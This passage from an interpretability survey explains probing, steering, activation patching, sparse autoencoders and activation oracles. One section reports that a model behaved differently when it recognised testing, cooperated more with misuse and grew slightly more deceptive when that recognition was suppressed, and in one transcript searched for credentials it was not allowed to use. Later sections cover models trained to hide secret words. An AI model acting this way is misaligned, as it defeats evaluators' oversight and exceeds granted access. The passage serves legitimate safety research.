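Each new token changes the probabilities by Bayes's rule. If η is the row vector of current probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix whose entries give the chance of producing token x while moving from one hidden state to another, the new probabilities are ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries.

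The first three rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after. A predictor that merged them would predict later tokens less well. Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, therefore groups two pasts together only if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. These groups, called causal states, are the coarsest grouping of pasts that loses no predictive power.

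In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct beliefs. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal. The map recovered this fractal from a plane within the 64-dimensional residual stream, so two weighted sums were enough to read the belief. It also worked on held-out data. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point.

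The second process produces two random bits, then their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token prediction. A linear map could recover the arrangement of these states from the activations of all the layers together, but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true ones with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. A plausible reason no single layer was enough is that the final layer needs only the next-token prediction, so distinctions that matter only for later tokens can disappear before it.

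This is a clear case of readings that succeed only in combination. However, the combined regression uses several times as many activations, so we should expect it to have some advantage over single layers. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, and they cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the same process perfectly without a linear encoding of beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) studies the mechanism and interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs.

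Later work found similar patterns in ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed. The best linear probes for the belief state had an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. For Mess3, one of the four families of processes, the true next-token probabilities determine the belief linearly, so linear probes could not show which of the two a model represents. In two of the other three families, the activations predicted beliefs better than the next-token probabilities did.

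The raw scores overstate the evidence. Balcells and colleagues also gave the models sequences of independent letters, then probed for the beliefs the original process would have implied given the last few letters. R² was still surprisingly high in three of the four families, probably because the activations preserve recent letters and a regression can approximate the belief from those. The better evidence is that R² was usually higher on the original sequences once the probe's target depended on enough letters, and that the size of this advantage correlated with the theoretical prediction (0.59 to 0.86).

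Recovering the computation can also take far fewer readings than the number of hidden states suggests. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into one stream of tokens. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in the activations. Wider networks, which had room for all 242, gave similar results. When noise made beliefs about the processes depend on one another, the networks still started with about ten dimensions and, if the noise was strong enough, later added more. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) similarly reports that linear probes can read the beliefs of two interacting agents separately.

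In all these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden process and could calculate the correct belief, which nobody can do for ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalents, and found 13 candidates. The paper calls this result preliminary, because features can fill out such a shape even if a position within it predicts nothing beyond what the individual features predict.

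### Following a result through a chain of reasoning

A series of readings, unlike a single score, can also show when a network prepares a piece of information. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) tested Ministral 3 8B Reasoning on 256 nested true-or-false expressions, each with 31 operations. The model got 99.2% of the final answers right when it worked through the operations in writing, and 59% when it had to answer immediately.

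For each operation, they split the activations by whether its result was true or false in the expression. They then calculated how many random dimensions it takes to keep the two groups linearly separable. A lower number means the result is easier to read. For 256 points placed at random, the number would be about 128.

At layer 20, this number dropped just before the model wrote an operation's result and then rose again. It dropped again, by less, when a later operation needed the result. This second drop happened even when the model had to write asterisks in place of the earlier results, so it was not just preparation for writing them out. By contrast, a trained linear probe's accuracy stayed above 90% throughout the next two operations.

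Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the network retains information, and easy separability as a sign that the information is ready for use. The timing fits this interpretation well, but the measure is correlational. An attention head reads particular directions rather than random ones, so it could in principle use a result even if separating it takes many random dimensions.

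### The cost in bits

However someone combines readings, counting sets a limit. Readings of b bits each have at most 2ᵇ outcomes, so r of them have at most 2^(rb) outcomes together. To distinguish 2ᵏ states, every state needs its own combined outcome, which requires

r ≥ k/b

One activation vector in the example model takes 65,536 bits. Distinguishing every possible vector would require at least 65,536 yes-or-no readings, or 4,096 readings of 16 bits, as many as there are activations. Takens's theorem does not violate this bound, because it assumes exact real numbers, which have unlimited digits.

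Most readings carry far less information than the bound allows. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) converted the activations of a video model into one of eight symbols, which could carry up to 3 bits. In three comparisons between contrasting kinds of action, each symbol carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits about which kind the video showed. If the symbols' errors were independent, settling a one-bit question would take at least 9 symbols in the best comparison and at least 28 in the worst.

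Recovering a computation can take far more bits than recovering a state. An input made up of 20 yes-or-no values takes 20 bits to specify, but an arbitrary rule that assigns a yes or no to each possible input takes 2²⁰ bits, or about a million. Knowing the rule's answers for a thousand inputs doesn't determine its answer for any other input, much as in Moore's theorem.

Knowing something about the rule in advance can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the observer knows that the answer is yes exactly when an odd number of inputs from some unknown subset are on. With 20 inputs there are 2²⁰ possible subsets, so the rule takes 20 bits to specify, and the observer can find it in 20 trials by switching on one input at a time. If the assumption is false, however, the observer may confidently infer the wrong rule.

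### Sparsity and the choice of probes

Sparsity is a more realistic assumption about networks. Suppose a layer can represent a million yes-or-no features but exactly ten are active at a time. There are about 2¹⁷⁸ ways to choose the ten, so the bound falls from a million yes-or-no readings to 178.

Readings can approach this bound only if each one responds to many features. Suppose one of eight features, numbered 0 to 7, is active. Three readings can identify it if each gives one binary digit of its number. The first reading then responds to features 4 to 7, the second to 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third to the odd-numbered features. Three probes that each detect only one feature, such as 0, 1 and 2, could not distinguish the other five, and testing features one at a time can take seven probes.

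Compressed sensing extends this idea to features with varying strengths. It needs far fewer random weighted sums than there are features, about the same as the number of dimensions needed for nonlinear recovery from superposition. Eftekhari and colleagues explain that random sums work because they approximately preserve the distances between sparse patterns, which also limits the error caused by noise. But the decoder has to know the directions of the features, which are usually what interpretability researchers are trying to find.

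Probes that people choose are rarely this efficient, because people tend to choose properties they have words for, and these often overlap. A hundred probes for threats, insults, harassment and similar properties might all be mixtures of the same ten directions. In a network of width 4,096, they would leave 4,086 dimensions unmeasured, and adding another hundred mixtures of those directions would not reduce that number. Researchers can check for this by computing the rank of the matrix of probe weights and how close the matrix is to having a lower rank.

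Random directions avoid this blind spot, since a random probe almost surely responds at least slightly to any given change in the activations. But a hundred random directions capture on average only 100/4,096, or 2.4%, of the squared length of a change, so noise or ordinary variation between inputs could easily hide a small change. Random directions also don't show what the change means, which is the main reason for using labelled probes.

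## What does changing the activations add to reading them?

Probe readings describe the activations, but even many readings combined do not show whether later layers use a property. To find that out, researchers change the activations and record what happens to the output. The three main ways to do this are removing a direction, adding one, and swapping activations between two inputs.

### Readable but unused

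Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task.

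They then fitted small nonlinear probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences, where guessing would be right half the time. The probes were 78% to 83% accurate on four networks trained only on the past tense, and 80% to 83% accurate on the same networks trained on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the word vectors that the networks started with, which already contained information about tense. When the networks started with random word vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, whether or not tense had varied in training.

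In an artificial version of the task, the sentences were strings of the letters a and b, and one string followed from another if both began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. The task did not require any information about c, but a probe detected it well above chance. Probes on smaller networks were less accurate, so limited capacity may cause a network to discard information that the task does not require.

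None of these networks was a transformer, but one clear case is enough to show that a high probe score does not imply that the network uses the property. This matters a lot for claims about how a network reaches its output, but little for a detector, which only has to predict the property.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to be wrong about the property. For example, a model might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Harding proposes testing such explanations by correcting the activations so that a probe classifies "waltzes"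 as a noun, then checking whether the model's performance improves.

### Removing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing a property from the activations. They fit a linear probe with weights w and subtract the component of each activation vector that lies along w:

h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)] w

Now w·h′ = 0 for every input, so this probe gives the same output for all of them. Another linear probe can often still predict the label using a different direction. So they fit a new probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until the best linear probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they run the rest of the network on the modified activations.

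They tried this on BERT's last layer, which is 768-dimensional and predicts words. In the main test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
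| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% (32%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe can read where phrases start, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues then gave the network the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, about what the same procedure gives with unaltered activations, so most of the loss seems to come from removing part of speech.

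Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, which destroys almost all the information there, whichever directions are chosen. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, targeted and random removal both left an accuracy of 4.67%.

A result at one layer is also weak evidence about other layers. When words in the input were hidden, removing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers, 5 to 7. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries there and retain only a trace of them at the end of the network.

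### What removal misses and what it damages

Subtracting directions removes only what a linear probe can find. In the small text classifier that stored mentions of a country in the size of a coordinate, linear probes were near chance from the start, so this procedure would have stopped without removing anything. BERT may also hold information that the procedure misses. After Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers evidently recovered most of the information from what remained.

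Removing the property can also damage features unrelated to it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when some of the activations encode the property perfectly. It is enough for another feature to agree with the property in the cases closest to the boundary between the two classes.

In a made-up network of width two, for example, the answer is the sign of the first activation, and the sign of the second encodes a property that the network never uses.

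| Activations | Correct answer | Property | After one removal | After two removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | + | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | − | + | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | − | − | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −3) | + | − | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

A probe with weights (0, 1) would read the property perfectly without using the first activation. But the widest gap between the two classes lies along (1, 1), so a probe fitted to maximise the gap uses both activations. Removing that direction makes the first and third cases identical, and the network's accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the network had relied on the property. A probe can still read the property in the other two cases, so the procedure continues, and the second removal erases all the remaining information.

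Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real classifiers. They trained the classifiers on data in which the property never varied, so they would not learn to use it, and then applied the removal procedure. The accuracy of a classifier that detected contradictions between sentences fell to chance whenever the property correlated with the task in the data used for removal. Accuracy fell below 60% for classifiers on two tweet tasks. Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In one artificial dataset, stopping when accuracy first dropped left the classifier more dependent on the property than it was at the start.

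Kumar and colleagues recommend checking for this by applying the procedure to a classifier known not to use the property. Removing random directions is not an adequate control, because a random direction is unlikely to align with the correlated feature. Without adequate checks, a drop in performance may come from removing a correlated feature, and the absence of a drop may mean the network is using a surviving copy.

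### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the activations while the network runs:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens whatever v encodes, and a negative α suppresses it. The direction v is often a difference of means, as in the simplest kind of probe.

The AI company Anthropic used steering to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results will be misleading. The experiment appears in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic built three directions from pairs of similar prompts. The first contrasted AI agents that recognise they are being tested with agents that do not, the second contrasted monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the third contrasted agents that behave differently when observed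 with agents that do not.

Researchers subtracted these directions at every layer of an early version of the model, at a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation vector in the middle layer. This was roughly the most they could subtract without often producing garbled or otherwise unusual text. As controls, they subtracted directions derived from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

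The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved moderately more. The largest change was that it cooperated more with people who tried to misuse it. Deception increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the directions suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

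This is some evidence that the model's good behaviour did not depend heavily on recognising tests. But a small change in behaviour does not show how much of the recognition Anthropic removed. Subtracting a fixed amount moves all activations equally. If activations score 5 along the direction during tests and 1 otherwise, subtracting 2 gives 3 and −1. The gap is still 4, so a probe with a new threshold would detect tests as well as before. The model may also encode the same information along other directions. The strength of the subtraction was limited by how much disturbance the model could tolerate, which need not match the strength of the signal. The small effect therefore has at least two possible explanations. Recognising a test may have little influence on the model's behaviour, or much of the recognition may have survived.

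Measuring evaluation awareness again after steering would help separate these explanations, but awareness is hard to measure well. The drop in written mentions is not enough, because the model usually did not mention its awareness. In Anthropic's behavioural tests of the model, 7.6% of its turns showed signs of awareness, most of them unwritten, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. These figures rely partly on a tool that describes activations in words. Anthropic also built a difference-of-means probe for evaluation awareness, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the tool's results. Anthropic's newer measurements, in the card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still show significant rates of awareness that the model does not always put into writing.

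The effect of steering can also reverse as the strength changes. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer for login credentials it was not supposed to use. Researchers steered it along a direction associated with unsafe and risky code. Subtracting the direction reduced the searching, and the model did the task by ordinary means. Adding it also reduced the searching, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount increased the bad behaviour and adding more reduced it. Testing only one strength would have given researchers a misleading picture of what this direction does.

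### Swapping activations between two inputs

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces some of a network's activations on one input with the corresponding activations from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher saves one component's activations on that sentence, then inserts them while running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

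A swap is a stricter test when the algorithm under study has several variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm computes p, which is 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it does not, computes q the same way for the second pair, and then compares p and q.

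Suppose a toy network stores the variables p and q in two activations, p + q and p − q, and outputs yes whenever p + q is not zero.

| | p | q | Activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A: red, red, blue, green | 1 | −1 | (0, 2) | no |
| Input B: red, blue, green, green | −1 | 1 | (0, −2) | no |
| Input A with p taken from B | −1 | −1 | (−2, 0) | yes |

The variable p lies along v = (1, 1)/√2, so the swap replaces A's component along v with B's:

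h′ = h_A + (v·h_B − v·h_A) v = (0, 2) − (2, 2) = (−2, 0)

Under the algorithm, the answer should change to yes, and it does. This is good evidence because neither input produces yes on its own, so the swap cannot have simply copied B's answer. Swapping single activations would have missed the variable. The first activation is 0 for both inputs, so swapping it changes nothing, and swapping the second turns A's whole state into B's.

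Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. In a real network they do not know v in advance, so distributed alignment search starts with a guess for v and adjusts it until swaps along that direction have the predicted effects as often as possible.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a general theory of such tests. Roughly, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always give matching results. This is stricter than closure because the predictions must also hold after an intervention.

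### Effects through unused pathways

A swap can have the predicted effect even if the network normally ignores the direction. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, so the network normally uses only the third.

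The input 2 gives hidden values (2, 0, 2). If we replace their component along (1, 1, 0) with the one from the input 6, whose hidden values are (6, 0, 6), the result is (4, 2, 2), and the output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. The output changes because the difference in the first unit pushes the second unit to 2, a value it never takes on any input. This makes it look as if the swap changed the place where the network stores x. Steering can work the same way. Adding 1 to the second unit raises the output by 2, although a probe could read nothing from that unit because it is always 0.

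Makelov and colleagues found what they believe is a real case in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and ends just before naming the person John is giving something to. The model has to supply that name, Mary. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find directions that encode which name came first, then swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

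| What they swapped | In the MLP of layer 8 | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect later layers | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, swapping the full activations slightly strengthened the correct answer, but swapping them along only one direction weakened it substantially. Most of that effect disappeared when the swap left out the part of the direction that later layers cannot read. In the residual stream, swapping along the direction still worked without that part, and other experiments supported the conclusion that the model uses this direction.

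*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. It attributes the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The objection partly holds for the toy network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal, so the distinction there depends on the choice of coordinates. But they respond that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

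A dormant pathway may be good enough for controlling the output. To learn how the model normally reaches its answer, a researcher can compare the effect of swapping activations along the direction with the effect of swapping them in full at the same place. But *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the direction Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also has a larger effect than the full swap, so a discrepancy is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that a direction is illusory. Checking that the altered activations are of ordinary size doesn't show whether a direction is illusory either, because a swap along one direction never moves the activations further than a full swap would.

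Interventions can also make a component look less important than it is. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers disable a component, normally inactive components in later layers can perform its function instead.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

All the swaps so far used directions, so they assumed that the network encodes each variable linearly. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Researchers could instead use a flexible, reversible function to translate the activations into the algorithm's variables, swap a variable, and translate the result back into activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that if any such function is allowed, an algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under fairly weak conditions:

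- the possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long,
- every layer preserves all the information about the input,
- at every layer, some activation vector produces each possible output, and
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The second condition is realistic for language models, given the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely produce different activations.

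The result occurs because the translating function can carry out the algorithm itself. The activations determine the input, so the function can identify the input and look up the value each variable should have. After a swap, it has to turn a new combination of variables back into activations, and it can choose any activation vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Such a match shows how flexible the function is but provides no evidence about how the network solves the task.

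Experiments suggest this is also a practical problem. Sutter and colleagues tried to match language models from the Pythia family to an algorithm for sentences like the one about Mary and John. With a flexible enough function, swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time in models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. In the largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, the match was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. With linear functions, the match followed the model's real performance much more closely and was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

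Sutter and colleagues lean towards using only linear functions for their own example, but say they cannot justify this formally. A linear test would miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. Causal tests therefore need an assumption about how the network encodes information, and researchers must choose between weak and powerful tools, as they do with probes. Even a fixed, simple way of matching variables to units may not identify a single algorithm, as Méloux and colleagues found with their small exclusive-or networks.

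Testing on new cases helps, but only if those cases vary the features the learned functions might depend on. The flexible functions of Sutter and colleagues generalised to new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from the training sentences, apparently because they had learned something specific to the training names.

### Setting the state of a physical system

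Experimenters in physics also learn more when they can set a system's state as well as read it. A falling barometer predicts rain, but turning its needle by hand does not change the weather, whereas heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure. Readings alone might show an equally strong correlation in both cases. Similarly, a direction that a probe can read may affect what the network does or may only correlate with it, and only an intervention can distinguish the two.

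The experimenter still learns only about the settings tried. Someone who hangs weights of up to one kilogram from a spring can measure its stiffness, but not the weight that would permanently stretch it. Similarly, steering a model at a strength of 0.1 does not show what would happen at 0.3, as the direction for risky code illustrates. Swaps provide many more tests than readings do, since 1,000 inputs can form 999,000 ordered pairs, but all of these tests use activations from the same 1,000 inputs.

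An experimenter can also put a network into states that no input would produce, such as a value of 2 in Makelov and colleagues' dormant unit. The network's response to such a state may have no bearing on its ordinary use. Interventions are most informative about a network's normal computation when the altered activations resemble those from real inputs in every direction that later layers can read, including directions the experimenter did not mean to change.

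## Do richer readouts escape these limits?

A linear probe measures a property chosen in advance, and the interventions described so far likewise test a chosen direction or variable. Some newer readouts return much more than a score, such as a list of active features, a ranking of words or a written description. Several need no labels, so they can bring up something nobody thought to look for. Their outputs are still far smaller than the activations, as the table shows for the example model.

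| Readout of one activation vector | Example of its output | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes or no | 1 |
| Activation oracle | A one-token answer to a question | 17 |
| Jacobian lens | The ten highest-ranked tokens, in order | 170 |
| Natural language autoencoder | A description of 600 characters | 600 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 114 active features out of 131,072, with their strengths | 3,100 |
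| None (the stored vector) | 4,096 numbers of 16 bits | 65,536 |

The figure for the description assumes one bit per character, which is close to Shannon's estimate for ordinary English. The other figures are upper limits. Some of a readout's bits can also be unrelated to the activations, which is a serious risk when a language model writes the output.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. Its encoder calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each feature i and sets low values to zero, which gives the feature's strength zᵢ. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from the directions dᵢ and a constant c:

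ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a measure of how many features are active)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. Researchers hope the learned features will match the concepts that the network stores in superposition.

One SAE in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) has about 131,000 features, of which 114 are active on average. Specifying which 114 are active takes about 1,300 bits, and giving their strengths at 16 bits each takes another 1,800. Researchers still have to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most or by asking a language model to label it from those texts. The labels can be wrong. One feature scored an AUROC of 0.989 on a task about Italy, but its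 automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

The list of features omits whatever the rebuilt vector misses, h − ĥ. Training penalises this error by its size rather than its effect on the network's output, so a direction with little variance can drop out even if later layers depend on it. A concept that is rare in the training texts can also drop out, because it adds little to the average error.

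The SAE's encoder also can't pick out a feature whose vector lies halfway between two others, because, like a linear probe, it applies a threshold to a weighted sum for each feature. A search for the fewest features that reproduce the activation vector would find that feature. Sparse coding is based on this idea and runs a new search for every input. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that it recovered features in superposition where SAEs failed.

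Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features make better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and ran Gemma-2-9B on the texts. For each dataset, they chose up to 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five ordinary methods applied to the model's activations. To avoid favouring methods that did well by chance, they selected the best method for each dataset on validation data, then measured its performance on test data.

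Adding SAE probes to the practitioner's options slightly lowered the average AUROC when data were plentiful. The practitioner chose them for 14 of the 113 datasets. SAE probes did not improve the average with few examples or very unequal classes, and in a direct comparison they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. They also tended to do worse when test texts differed from training texts. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English words.

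Earlier work had reported a small advantage for SAE features pooled over all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced an advantage of this kind, but much of it came from comparing pooled SAE probes with ordinary probes that read only the last token. On 60 datasets, the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time in that comparison, but 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also pool information across tokens.

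Later results mostly agree. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known, so the labels are certain. On F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, the best SAE reached about 0.88 and logistic probes reached 0.974 on the most frequent features. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a new design that clearly beats older SAEs on one benchmark but only marginally on the 113 datasets. Some results are more favourable, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that they need not contradict the negative ones, because the studies differ in how they pool tokens, select features and choose baselines.

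Labelled classification is also the task that suits ordinary probes best. SAEs are attractive mainly because they can suggest properties without labels, and Kantamneni and colleagues found two faults in their datasets this way. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a feature that responded to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature did not match many of the labels, and a vote among three language models marked 25% of a sample of the labels as wrong. The researchers later found that an ordinary probe could have exposed either fault, but only if they had gone looking for it.

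### Asking a language model about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". The researchers scale the recorded activations to match the length of the vectors at the placeholders, then add them to those vectors after the oracle's second layer.

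The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. These include questions about instructions the model received, ordinary classification questions, and questions about which words come just before or after the position the activations came from. The last kind needs no human labels, so any text can supply more of them.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on twenty models that had each learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. Given activations from prompts that did not contain the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal access. On a second test, where models followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best such earlier method scored 52%. The oracle's training data included no activations from fine-tuned models.

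But an oracle can answer correctly without reading anything that the network worked out. It may be able to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answer from that text and its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this on two earlier methods. One of them, latent interpretation tuning, also trains a model to answer questions about activations.

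Li and colleagues first removed the activations. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a Llama model that read only the input text was right 64% of the time on average, the same as the trained method. A Ministral model that read only the text did better than the trained method, at 68% against 61%. Li and colleagues also trained a model to turn activations back into text and answered the questions from its reconstruction. This matched the trained method on most of the tasks. Benchmarks like these cannot show that a description reflects the network's computation, for the same reason that a probe's score means little when the baseline is just as high.

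They next fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people, which gave it facts that the describing model lacked. They then asked the describing model about the target model's activations.

| Facts the target model learned | Country of origin correct |
|---|---|
| Typical for the person's name | 72% |
| Shuffled between people | 3% |
| Invented names and invented attributes | 0% |

With the shuffled facts, the answers matched the original, typical attributes better than the ones the target model had learned. Li and colleagues also reversed the mismatch, so that only the describing model had learned about the invented people. The describing model then gave the attributes it had learned 12% to 45% of the time, although the target model had never learned them.

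The reversed experiment is strong evidence that such a model can answer from its own knowledge. The zeros in the table are harder to interpret. The target model could answer questions about the invented people, so its weights contained the facts, but the facts may have been missing from the recorded activations. A logistic probe in a related experiment was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues report results that count against the stronger conclusion that these methods never go beyond the input. General knowledge is not enough to identify which of twenty secret words a particular model has. They also report recovering biographical facts that existed only in a fine-tuned model's weights, the kind of test that the earlier methods failed. Even so, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) treats text reconstruction as a confound that makes oracles hard to evaluate, and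 it attributes some of their weaknesses to the standard training data.

### A concept that a probe finds and an oracle omits

An oracle may also fail to mention something that is clearly present in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. In the clearest case, where the models were fine-tuned only on giving helpful hints, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model became especially bad at finding "leaf".

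| The oracle learned from the activations of | Hidden word named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Each oracle had a blind spot for the word it was trained on. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

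A linear probe on a late layer of the oracle itself still identified the hidden word far more often than the 20% expected by chance. The probability of the correct word recovered most when Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the oracle's fine-tuning only in layers 18 to 23. So the oracle's activations encoded the word, but its later processing kept the word out of the answer. This is plausibly because the hidden concept was present throughout the oracle's training, whatever the question, and so never helped it choose an answer.

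Karvonen and colleagues train their oracles on the original model and apply them to fine-tuned versions, the arrangement that scored 94% here. This avoids the problem if a version of the model without the hidden concept exists, but an auditor who has only the suspect model could not do this. The experiment covers five words and one model family, so it is unclear how often oracles would miss real concepts in this way.

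### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, and researchers have known answers only for a limited range of questions. Natural language autoencoders avoid this by using the activation itself as the answer key. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector h into a written description z. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two at Anthropic to minimise

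the average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

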